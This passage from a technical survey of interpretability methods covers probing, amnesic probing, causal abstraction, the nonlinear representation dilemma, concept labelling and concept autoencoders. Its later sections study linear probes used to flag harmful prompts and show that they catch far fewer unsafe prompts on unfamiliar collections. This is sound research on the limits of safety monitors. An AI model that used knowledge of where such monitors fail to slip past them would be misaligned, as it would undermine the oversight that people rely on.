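| Free | one hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| Free | two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The probe's accuracy suggests that the model represents the free grids better, but the gaps suggest the opposite. The free grids include those reached after only one to five actions, and a probe can probably compute many of these by itself from the start of the program.

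The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Swapping only "move" and "turn left" gave almost the same gaps as the permutation of three actions, but swapping "turn left" and "turn right" gave gaps of about zero. Jin and Rinard explain that this second swap usually reflects the robot's path, so a model that tracks the real robot also makes the reflected one easy to read. A zero gap from one valid baseline is therefore no evidence against the model, and a positive gap from any valid baseline is enough to show that the model represents the concept. This rule holds for true expected accuracies, but an investigator who measures accuracies against many baselines needs to allow for the chance that one gap is positive by luck.

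This method doesn't require a simple probe. Jin and Rinard call the probe's size and training moderators because they can change the size of the gap but aren't on the path from the training text to the model. A positive gap from a large probe is therefore as good evidence as one from a small probe.

This method works only if the alternative world produces different text. Arbitrary part-of-speech tags leave the text unchanged, so training in either world produces the same model and both effects are zero by definition. Few concepts in natural language have alternative rules as clear as those of the grid world, or a symmetry to show that both sets of rules would be equally easy for a model.

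### Information that a model never uses

Even if the model's activations do carry the concept, the concept may have no effect on the model's behaviour. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with one neuron added to a hidden layer. The neuron's value is $-1$ if the subject of the sentence is masculine and $+1$ if it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe on this neuron predicts gender perfectly, but deleting the neuron wouldn't change any of the model's outputs.

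*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for a stricter notion of representation, which can help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. This notion has three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about the concept | train a probe and check that its held-out loss is low |
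| Use | the system uses that information to perform its task | reduce the information and check that the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | the activations can be wrong about an input | correct the activations where they are wrong |

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. An ordinary probing experiment tests the information condition, which the inert gender neuron meets even though it fails the condition of use.

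To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This can explain the error only if some activations represent the word's part of speech, and do so incorrectly here. Changing them to indicate a noun should then help BERT classify the sentence correctly. A probe's accuracy can't test such an explanation, because it counts every disagreement with the true label as the probe's error, even when the model misrepresents the word.

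The test for use is harder to define than it looks. Harding measures the information that a single activation carries, relative to a probe $q$, by how certain the probe is:

$$-H\big(q(h(x))\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe assigns. It doesn't matter whether the probe is right. An intervention $a$, which changes the activation from $h(x)$ to $a(h(x))$, removes information about the concept if

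$$H\big(q(a(h(x)))\big) > H\big(q(h(x))\big)$$

for every successful probe $q$ in a set $G$. The set should contain the probes that plausibly resemble the way the rest of the model reads the concept. If the rest of the model is linear, for instance, $G$ should contain only linear probes. Harding considers a full definition of $G$ an open problem, so the choice of hypothesis class comes back in the test for use.

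The intervention should also leave everything else in the activation unchanged. In the four-point example, suppose that the rest of the model outputs whether $u$ is positive and ignores $v$. A probe that multiplies the coordinates still reads concept B perfectly. Setting $v$ to 0 makes the product 0, so the probe gives B a probability of one half. The model's output stays the same, which correctly indicates that the model doesn't use B. Setting $u$ to 0 has the same effect on the probe, but it ruins the output because it also erases concept A. An investigator who tried only this second intervention would wrongly conclude that the model uses B.

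Nor can anyone remove B and nothing else. Any activation that still determines both $u$ and $v$ also determines whether they agree.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by removing a concept and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. With a linear probe for French whose weight vector is $w$, the basic step is

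$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

This deletes the part of the activation that lies along $w$. The probe's weighted sum is then 0 for every text, so the probe always gives the same output. Other directions may still separate French from non-French texts, so the investigator trains a new probe on what is left, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing.

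If the model now predicts French words much worse, it was probably using something in the deleted directions. Deleting directions always does some damage, so the model should be compared with one that has lost the same number of random directions. Even then, the deleted directions may have carried information about more than French. If most of the French texts in the sample were about football, the model may also have lost some of its information about football.

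Linear removal can also miss a concept. If the rest of the model computes $uv$, it uses concept B, but linear probes extract no usable information about B from the layer, so the procedure would stop before removing anything.

### Changing a concept's value

Replacing a concept's value is a sharper test than removing the concept, because the investigator can predict exactly what the model should do next. Causal abstraction uses this idea to compare a network with a simple algorithm that it might be carrying out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$ and whether $x_3$ equals $x_4$, then outputs 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

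They pair it with a small network whose first hidden layer has four units,

$$H_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1), \quad H_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_3 - x_4), \quad H_4 = \mathrm{relu}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The hypothesis is that $H_1$ and $H_2$ together represent "$x_1$ equals $x_2$". Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is 1 if they differ.

To test this, we run the network on a base input, $(1,1,0,0)$, and a source input, $(1,0,0,0)$. Both pairs are equal in the base input, so the output is 1. We then rerun the base input with the values of $H_1$ and $H_2$ replaced by those from the source. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. In the algorithm, the same change makes "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" false and leaves the other answer true, so the output should become 0. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output will also become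 0, and it will match the algorithm's for every other choice of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs from two causal models under corresponding interventions aren't enough to show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction therefore assigns each variable its own group of units, as in the example.

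In large models a concept rarely has its own units, so researchers change the coordinates of the layer. They apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations of the base and the source. They then replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $\phi$ so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Its original version allows only rotations (in practice, orthogonal matrices), much as many probing studies allow only linear probes.

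### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, a network can pass the test for any algorithm that solves the same task, so we learn almost nothing when it passes.

The model that outputs the sign of $u$ is small enough to see this happen. Consider an algorithm that first computes the product $uv$, which is concept B, and then multiplies the result by $v$. It gives the right answer, because $uv \cdot v = u$, but the network simply reads $u$ and does neither multiplication. Now let the alignment map be

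$$\phi(u, v) = (uv,\ v),$$

which is invertible on the four points. Take a base $(u_b, v_b)$ and a source $(u_s, v_s)$, exchange the first new coordinate, and map back. The result is

$$u' = u_s v_s \cdot v_b,$$

which is exactly what the algorithm outputs when its value for B comes from the source. The network matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and source, so by this test it computes B. The multiplication took place in the map. No linear map can pass the test here, because with the base $(1,1)$ the output would have to depend on the source through B, and a straight boundary can't separate the points where B holds from the others.

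The general theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. For each possible output, every layer must have an activation that leads to it. The network must have enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. It must also solve the task. The theorem covers interventions with values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

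Roughly, the assumption that different inputs produce different activations means that a map can recover the input from its activation and then compute any variable of the algorithm. The assumption about outputs means that the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions are reasonable for language models, though the one about outputs can fail in theory. Nikolaou and colleagues' result that transformers are almost always one-to-one supports the assumption about activations.

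A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so the paper also reports experiments with trained maps. In one task, a language model is given a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The experiments tried to align Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm whose one hidden variable records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size tested. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, with the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though they can't do the task.

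The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy before training began and throughout it. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

Philosophers met the same problem decades earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that preserves the steps. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many that this was too permissive and that a theory has to restrict the mappings. Similarly, an unrestricted probe can find any concept in a one-to-one layer, and an unrestricted alignment map can find any algorithm in a network that meets the five assumptions. Intervening on the activations gives evidence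 about whether the model uses a concept only to the extent that the map isn't doing the computation itself.

### How to restrict the map

Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes was never settled, and that most of its proposals carry over to causal abstraction. Arora and colleagues have already used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks with causal abstraction. One can also plot interchange accuracy against the complexity of the map, as Pimentel and colleagues did for probes. If there is good reason to think the concept is encoded linearly, Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps. Their results on the Juana task seem to support this, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

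Linear maps have a problem of their own, as *Parasite Features* shows with the inert gender neuron. Let $g$ be that neuron's value and let $n$ be the model's direction for grammatical number, where a positive value makes the next verb plural. A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between the two. Exchanging the activations along it gives

$$n' = n_b + \tfrac12\big[(g_s - g_b) + (n_s - n_b)\big].$$

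Suppose singular subjects have $n = -0.5$ (an invented value). If the base sentence is about a man and the source is about a woman, then $n' = -0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 0.5$, and "the man next to the counter" continues with "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to control the verb, though the model never uses the gender neuron. This particular illusion is easy to expose, because copying from one sentence about a woman to another leaves the verb singular, contradicting the supposed rule.

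Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS also finds such spurious features in real models when it uses linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their examples are grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful feature must pass the intervention test, but that passing doesn't show a feature is faithful, even with linear maps.

Another check is whether the map works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. In the Juana task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the nonlinear map did badly when the test texts shared no names with the training texts. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of their order. But the same kind of map had passed on new texts that reused the training names, so the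 result of this check depends on which inputs are held out.

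## Which choices remain with the investigator, and how much do they change the result?

To run any of the tests described so far, an investigator has to decide which concepts to test, what each concept's name covers, which inputs to use as counterexamples, and what score is good enough. The definitions work with whatever she decides. These decisions affect only a few awkward texts when the concept is French, such as the essay full of Baudelaire, but many more when it is envy or harm.

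### Writing a rule for ambition

*What are They Thinking?* describes how a team of researchers wrote labelling rules for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they drafted a definition, asked a language model for examples without showing it the draft, and labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. If they noticed they were relying on something the draft didn't mention, they added it. They reached the final definition after two or three rounds.

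The definitions still leave room for disagreement. The team defined democracy as a system of governance with equal rights, the rule of law and leaders who answer to the people. In one of the dataset's positive examples, a woman suggests that "perhaps the online community could decide", which someone applying the definition strictly would probably label 0.

For two of the concepts we know how much people disagreed. Four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 in both cases. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

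$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If both labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about one text in eight.

The team then dropped the texts on which the annotators were too divided or unsure, 37 for ambition and 29 for envy. GPT-4o, following the final definitions, agreed with the annotators on 98% of the remaining texts for ambition and 93% for envy, so the team used it to label the thousands of examples for the probes. Those percentages cover only texts that people found fairly clear. Only one person did the checking for investigation and democracy, so nobody knows how much a second person would have disagreed.

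### Two labellings of "harmful"

Even if two labellers disagree about only a few texts, probes trained on their labels can have very different directions. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, $a$, is $+1$ if a request contains alarming words and $-1$ if it doesn't. The second, $i$, is $+1$ if the person intends harm and $-1$ otherwise.

| Request | $a$ | $i$ | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
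| How can I kill a person? | $+1$ | $+1$ | 45% |
| How do I bake bread? | $-1$ | $-1$ | 45% |
| How can I kill a Python process? | $+1$ | $-1$ | 5% |
| How do I get my grandmother to sign away her house without reading the deed? | $-1$ | $+1$ | 5% |

One labeller works for a general chatbot and calls a request harmful if answering it would help someone do harm, so her labels follow $i$. Another works for a children's homework site and calls a request harmful if its wording might frighten a child, so his labels follow $a$. Both rules are reasonable, and they agree on 90% of requests.

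The widest-margin linear probe has direction $(0,1)$ for her labels and $(1,0)$ for his, so the two directions are at right angles. Each probe would still score 90% on the other labeller's data but would misclassify every disputed request.

The difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples gives another direction for each labeller. Among the requests she calls harmful, $a$ averages $0.8$, because most of them also contain alarming words. Her direction is therefore proportional to $(0.8, 1)$ and his to $(1, 0.8)$, which are only 13° apart. With a threshold of zero, each direction also classifies every request correctly by its labeller's rule. So we can't tell from perfect accuracy whether the two concepts have nearly the same direction or unrelated ones.

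Dropping the disputed requests, as the ambition team did with its doubtful texts, would make the labels look cleaner but remove the only evidence that distinguishes the two rules. Both labellers would then get the direction $(1,1)$, and the Python and grandmother questions would fall exactly on the probe's boundary.

### Changing the negatives

The Python question comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train linear probes for harmful requests on four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested the probes on prompts from two other collections. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but its moderation process judged safe. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, such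 as a request for tips on staying healthy. The scores are AUCs, the same measure as AUROC.

| Unsafe test prompts | Safe test prompts | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest, with the same alarming words | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| OR-Bench, toxic | OR-Bench, harmless but alarming | 0.669 to 0.840 |
| OR-Bench, toxic | Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0.944 to 0.998 |

The last two rows use the same probes and the same 655 unsafe prompts, so their results differ only because of the negatives. An investigator who tested against ordinary instructions would report a nearly perfect detector of harm, even though the same detector is mediocre at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

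The gap between the first two rows could come from differences in who wrote the prompts, how they wrote them, or the rules for labeling them. XSTest's labels record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, while OR-Bench's record the verdicts of its moderation process.

Tsatsos also trained a classifier on short character sequences from the prompt text alone. It scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on the OR-Bench prompts. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but as little as 0.03 higher on OR-Bench. The probes are therefore partly detecting wording typical of harmful requests, which a text classifier can also detect.

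The main aim of the study was to find out whether a probe still works after developers replace the model. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model, a chat version and a reasoning model "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on text that R1 produced). AUC changed by between $-0.011$ and $+0.027$ on XSTest and by between $-0.015$ and $+0.053$ on the alarming OR-Bench prompts. Going from XSTest to OR-Bench with the original model, by contrast, lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24. In these four families, then, the choice of test prompts mattered more than the replacement of the network. (All the reasoning models came from one distillation recipe, so others may behave differently.)

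This stability looks odd at first, because the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a model and its successor. A short calculation makes it less odd. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ widths apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two classes are round clouds and the true direction rotates by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d$. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models actually kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

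### Accurate probes that miss the concept

Changing the test set can show that a probe relies on something other than its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and built probes without using any examples of the concept. They worked with ResNet-50, an image classifier rather than a generative model, but their linear probes are standard.

For the concept "horse", researchers trained a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more horseless images and collected 50 that it mistook for horses. Then they trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from ordinary horseless images. They tested both probes on real horses and repeated the procedure for 147 other concepts. On average, the standard probes reached 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes reached 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes trained on mistakes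 achieved 24 of the 31 percentage points that the standard probes gained over guessing.

The directions were similar too, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept, such as roads and vegetation for cars. The probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly detecting whether sky was there.

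The experiment may overstate the problem a little. A cow that the first probe mistakes for a horse has four legs and a coat, as horses do, so a probe trained on cows would score well on horses for partly legitimate reasons.

The second test replaces the background of each test image. Standard probes scored 82.9% on the original images and 55.1% on the altered ones. Probes trained to match the object's outline scored lower on the original images, at 63.3%, but higher on the altered ones, at 59.0%. No method scored above 61% on the altered images, so some of the loss may come from the unnatural look of a horse pasted onto a random scene.

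More training data helped the standard probes but did little for directions found by subtracting averages. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without it hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Averaging likewise mixed alarming words into the investigator's "harmful" direction, even though wording and intent did not match in 10% of the requests.

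Researchers have tried to prevent such shortcuts by choosing their data more carefully. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* warns that simple probes for truthfulness often detect a topic instead, such as geography, and therefore combines statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and counterfactual statements. The ambition study uses pairs of examples that copy the sentence structure of the same line from an old book, but only one example in each pair expresses ambition. In one pair, Jake aims for a million followers and Sarah needs the followers to see something.

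The pairs match in structure but differ in vocabulary, which may be enough for a probe to separate them. A probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy on the average of Llama-3-8B's initial word vectors, before the model had combined any words. Probes on the last token reached 91% and 92% in later layers, so most of the accuracy on these short texts was available from a bag of words. On stories of 32 sentences, probing the averages stopped working, but the last-token probe's output still rose and fell with the ambitious sentences. This is better evidence that the model's computation contributes something beyond vocabulary.

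### Choosing which concepts to test

The ambition paper says it chose its four concepts "somewhat arbitrarily". All four probes worked, but the paper cautions that the results may not extend to every concept. The small sample alone justifies this caution. Even if the four were a random sample of human concepts, four successes out of four would be compatible, at the 95% level, with probes that work for only 47% of concepts, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$.

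Testing a single concept can also make an ordinary result look special. Distillation rotated a model's "safety direction" by 30° to 35°, but it seems to rotate directions in general. Tsatsos compared the safety direction with 38 others built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Of these, 35 came from splitting XSTest's eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 in three of the four model families and slightly less than all 35 in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

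### What score is good enough

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The assumption sets no threshold for "consistently", and the choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. If we require an AUC of 0.8, all four of Tsatsos's models represent harmfulness on XSTest, but only the largest does on the alarming OR-Bench prompts. If we instead require the probe to clearly beat a text-only classifier, all four pass on XSTest and three pass on OR-Bench. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe scored 0.669 on OR-Bench against the text classifier's 0.640, with overlapping margins of error.

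Anyone who uses a probe as an alarm needs a second threshold, the score above which a prompt counts as unsafe. AUC can't be used to choose this threshold because it depends only on how the prompts rank. The natural choice is the score at which the probe gives "unsafe" a probability of one half. The first three columns of numbers below use that threshold. For the last column, Tsatsos chose the threshold that flags 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

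| Model | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | Toxic prompts flagged at the XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsafe prompts caught at most 34% of them in another collection. Some of this drop may come from how the threshold was set rather than from the change of prompts. The probes were trained on all of XSTest, and training pushes the scores of the training examples away from the boundary. If Tsatsos set the threshold using those scores, it would have been too strict for any new prompts. Either way, anyone who deploys such a probe has to set the threshold again on data like their own.

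### Reporting uncertainty instead of a single answer

One proposed remedy is for the probe to report how much its answer depends on the examples it happened to get. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, replace the single trained classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. Before seeing any labels, the probability $g(h)$ that a representation $h$ has the concept follows a Beta distribution,

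$$g(h) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon, \epsilon).$$

A positive label at $h$ changes this to $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon + s, \epsilon)$, and a negative one to $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon, \epsilon + s)$, where $s$ is the weight given to one example. Each label also affects the predictions for other inputs, and the effect is stronger when the angle between their representations is smaller. The method implements this with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. With the angle-based rule, these functions are essentially linear, so the probe is still closely related to an ordinary linear probe.

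The benefit is that two kinds of doubt are measured separately. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more examples wouldn't change that, because the concept is fuzzy. If somebody shows you an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket", you might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but more examples would help. Wang and colleagues measure fuzziness by the average entropy of the label once $g$ is known, and call it alea. They measure how much evidence the probe has by the negative entropy of $g$, and call it episteme.

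| Question about an olive | Probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is an olive on a tree a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the probability is close to the human figure and alea is near its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, as one would hope. In the second row, episteme is low, as it should be, but the probability is 91%, much higher than the 60% imagined for a person. A user who looked only at the probability would be misled.

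In the "harmful" example, such a probe's output would reveal if the disputed requests were missing from the training data. Trained only on the murder question and the bread question, the probe would give the Python question a probability of one half, with lower episteme than for the requests it had seen. If the data included both labellers' conflicting answers, the disagreement would appear as alea. But if the investigator used only one labeller's answers, nothing in the output would indicate that the other rule exists, because the method measures uncertainty only after the investigator has chosen a rule and labelled the data with it.

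It also adds choices, including the value of $\epsilon$. For a single positive label with $s = 1$, the average of the Beta distribution at that point is $(\epsilon + 1)/(2\epsilon + 1)$, which is 67% if $\epsilon = 1$ and 92% if $\epsilon = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues intend $\epsilon$ to express whether the user expects the concept to be fuzzy, so choosing its value means making a judgement about the concept. Labels matter just as much when there are few of them. In one demonstration with an image model, a probe trained on a rabbit labelled positive and a dog labelled negative gave a new rabbit a probability of 0.6. Adding a second rabbit labelled positive raised this probability, while labelling that same picture negative lowered it to 0.37.

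### Discovering concepts without labels

A more radical remedy is to do without labels and let an algorithm find the concepts. Kůr and colleagues describe a large family of such methods as concept autoencoders. An encoder $E$ turns the layer's vector $h(x)$ into $k$ concept values, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the vector from them. Three errors matter, each a root mean square over the input distribution. With $f(x) = g(h(x))$ as before,

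$$\mathrm{RE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - D(E(h(x)))\|^2}$$

is the reconstruction error, and

$$\mathrm{FE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - g(D(E(h(x))))\|^2}$$

is the fidelity error, the change in the model's output when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. The completeness error,

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \inf_{\eta} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \eta(E(h(x)))\|^2},$$

is the smallest error with which any function $\eta$ could recover the output from the concept values. They prove that

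$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L_g\,\mathrm{RE},$$

provided that the rest of the model, $g$, never magnifies the distance between two vectors by more than a factor $L_g$. The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying $g$ is one of the functions that $\eta$ could be. The second holds because $g$ can magnify each reconstruction error by at most $L_g$.

The four-point example shows how loose or tight this can be. Suppose the rest of the model outputs $3u$, so $L_g = 3$, and the encoder keeps only one coordinate while the decoder sets the other to 0.

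| Coordinate kept | RE | Bound, $3 \times$ RE | FE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both autoencoders reconstruct the layer equally badly, though one keeps everything the output depends on and the other keeps none of it. A small reconstruction error guarantees that the concepts nearly determine the output, but little follows from a large one. On ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at the layer just before the output and about a tenth of the bound slightly earlier in the network. Further from the output, the factors of the later layers multiply, so five layers with a factor of 3 each would give $L_g = 243$, and the bound might then be nearly uninformative.

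The investigator might also want to know how much each concept contributed to an output. Kůr and colleagues compare three rules. Insertion starts from zero and adds one concept, occlusion starts from the full set and removes one, and the third rule multiplies each concept's value by the output's sensitivity to it. If the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, all three rules agree and the contributions add up to the output exactly. But if the concepts are $u$ and $v$ and the output is $uv$, as in concept B, insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, while the other two rules give each $uv$. The contributions then add up to 0 under insertion and to twice the output under the other two rules.

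None of these guarantees covers what the concepts mean. An encoder that returns the layer's vector unchanged has zero reconstruction error, so its concepts are complete, but they reveal nothing new about the layer. The investigator still has to choose $k$, inspect the inputs that activate each concept, and name it. Kůr and colleagues state that the concepts' meaning needs a separate evaluation. *What are They Thinking?* points out that the concepts also cannot be specified in advance, which is a drawback for monitoring because someone who needs a detector for envy may not get one. Discovery does have one practical advantage. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that people tend to examine a discovered direction closely because it has no name yet, but rarely question a probe trained on pictures of horses.

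### When is the discovered set of concepts unique?

Perfect reconstruction doesn't limit an algorithm to one set of concepts, so the investigator still has a choice to make at this stage. In the four-point example, an encoder could return $(u, v)$ or, like the alignment map described earlier, $(uv, v)$, and either would allow perfect reconstruction. In both cases the two values are also independent and evenly split between $+1$ and $-1$, so no amount of data from this layer can show whether A or B is the more basic concept.

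Identifiability theorems state assumptions under which only one answer is possible, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the concepts or switching which value counts as positive. Jin and Rinard's bound values, which the training data determine, are a related idea.

An investigator can assume that the true concepts are independent. This doesn't help with the balanced four-point data. Suppose instead that $u$ is positive 80% of the time and, independently, $v$ is positive 70% of the time. Ignoring order and sign, there are only three ways to describe the four points by two yes-or-no concepts: $(u, v)$, $(uv, v)$ and $(u, uv)$. When $v$ is positive, $uv$ is positive 80% of the time, but when $v$ is negative, $uv$ is positive only 20% of the time, so $uv$ and $v$ are not independent. The same check rules out $(u, uv)$. Only $(u, v)$ satisfies the assumption, so the concepts are identified.

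If none of the three descriptions passes, this assumption must be false. The data can't confirm it, though, because the same percentages would result if some process first fixed $v$ and then made the coordinates agree with a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on $v$. B would then be one of the true causes, but the procedure would still return $u$.

The concepts that people care about are often not independent. In the "harmful" example, alarming words and harmful intent go together 90% of the time, so the test rejects $(a, i)$, the pair that the two labellers were arguing about. It accepts the other two pairs, $(a, ai)$ and $(i, ai)$, where $ai$ is positive if the wording matches the intent, because they match 90% of the time whether or not the words are alarming and whether or not the intent is harmful.
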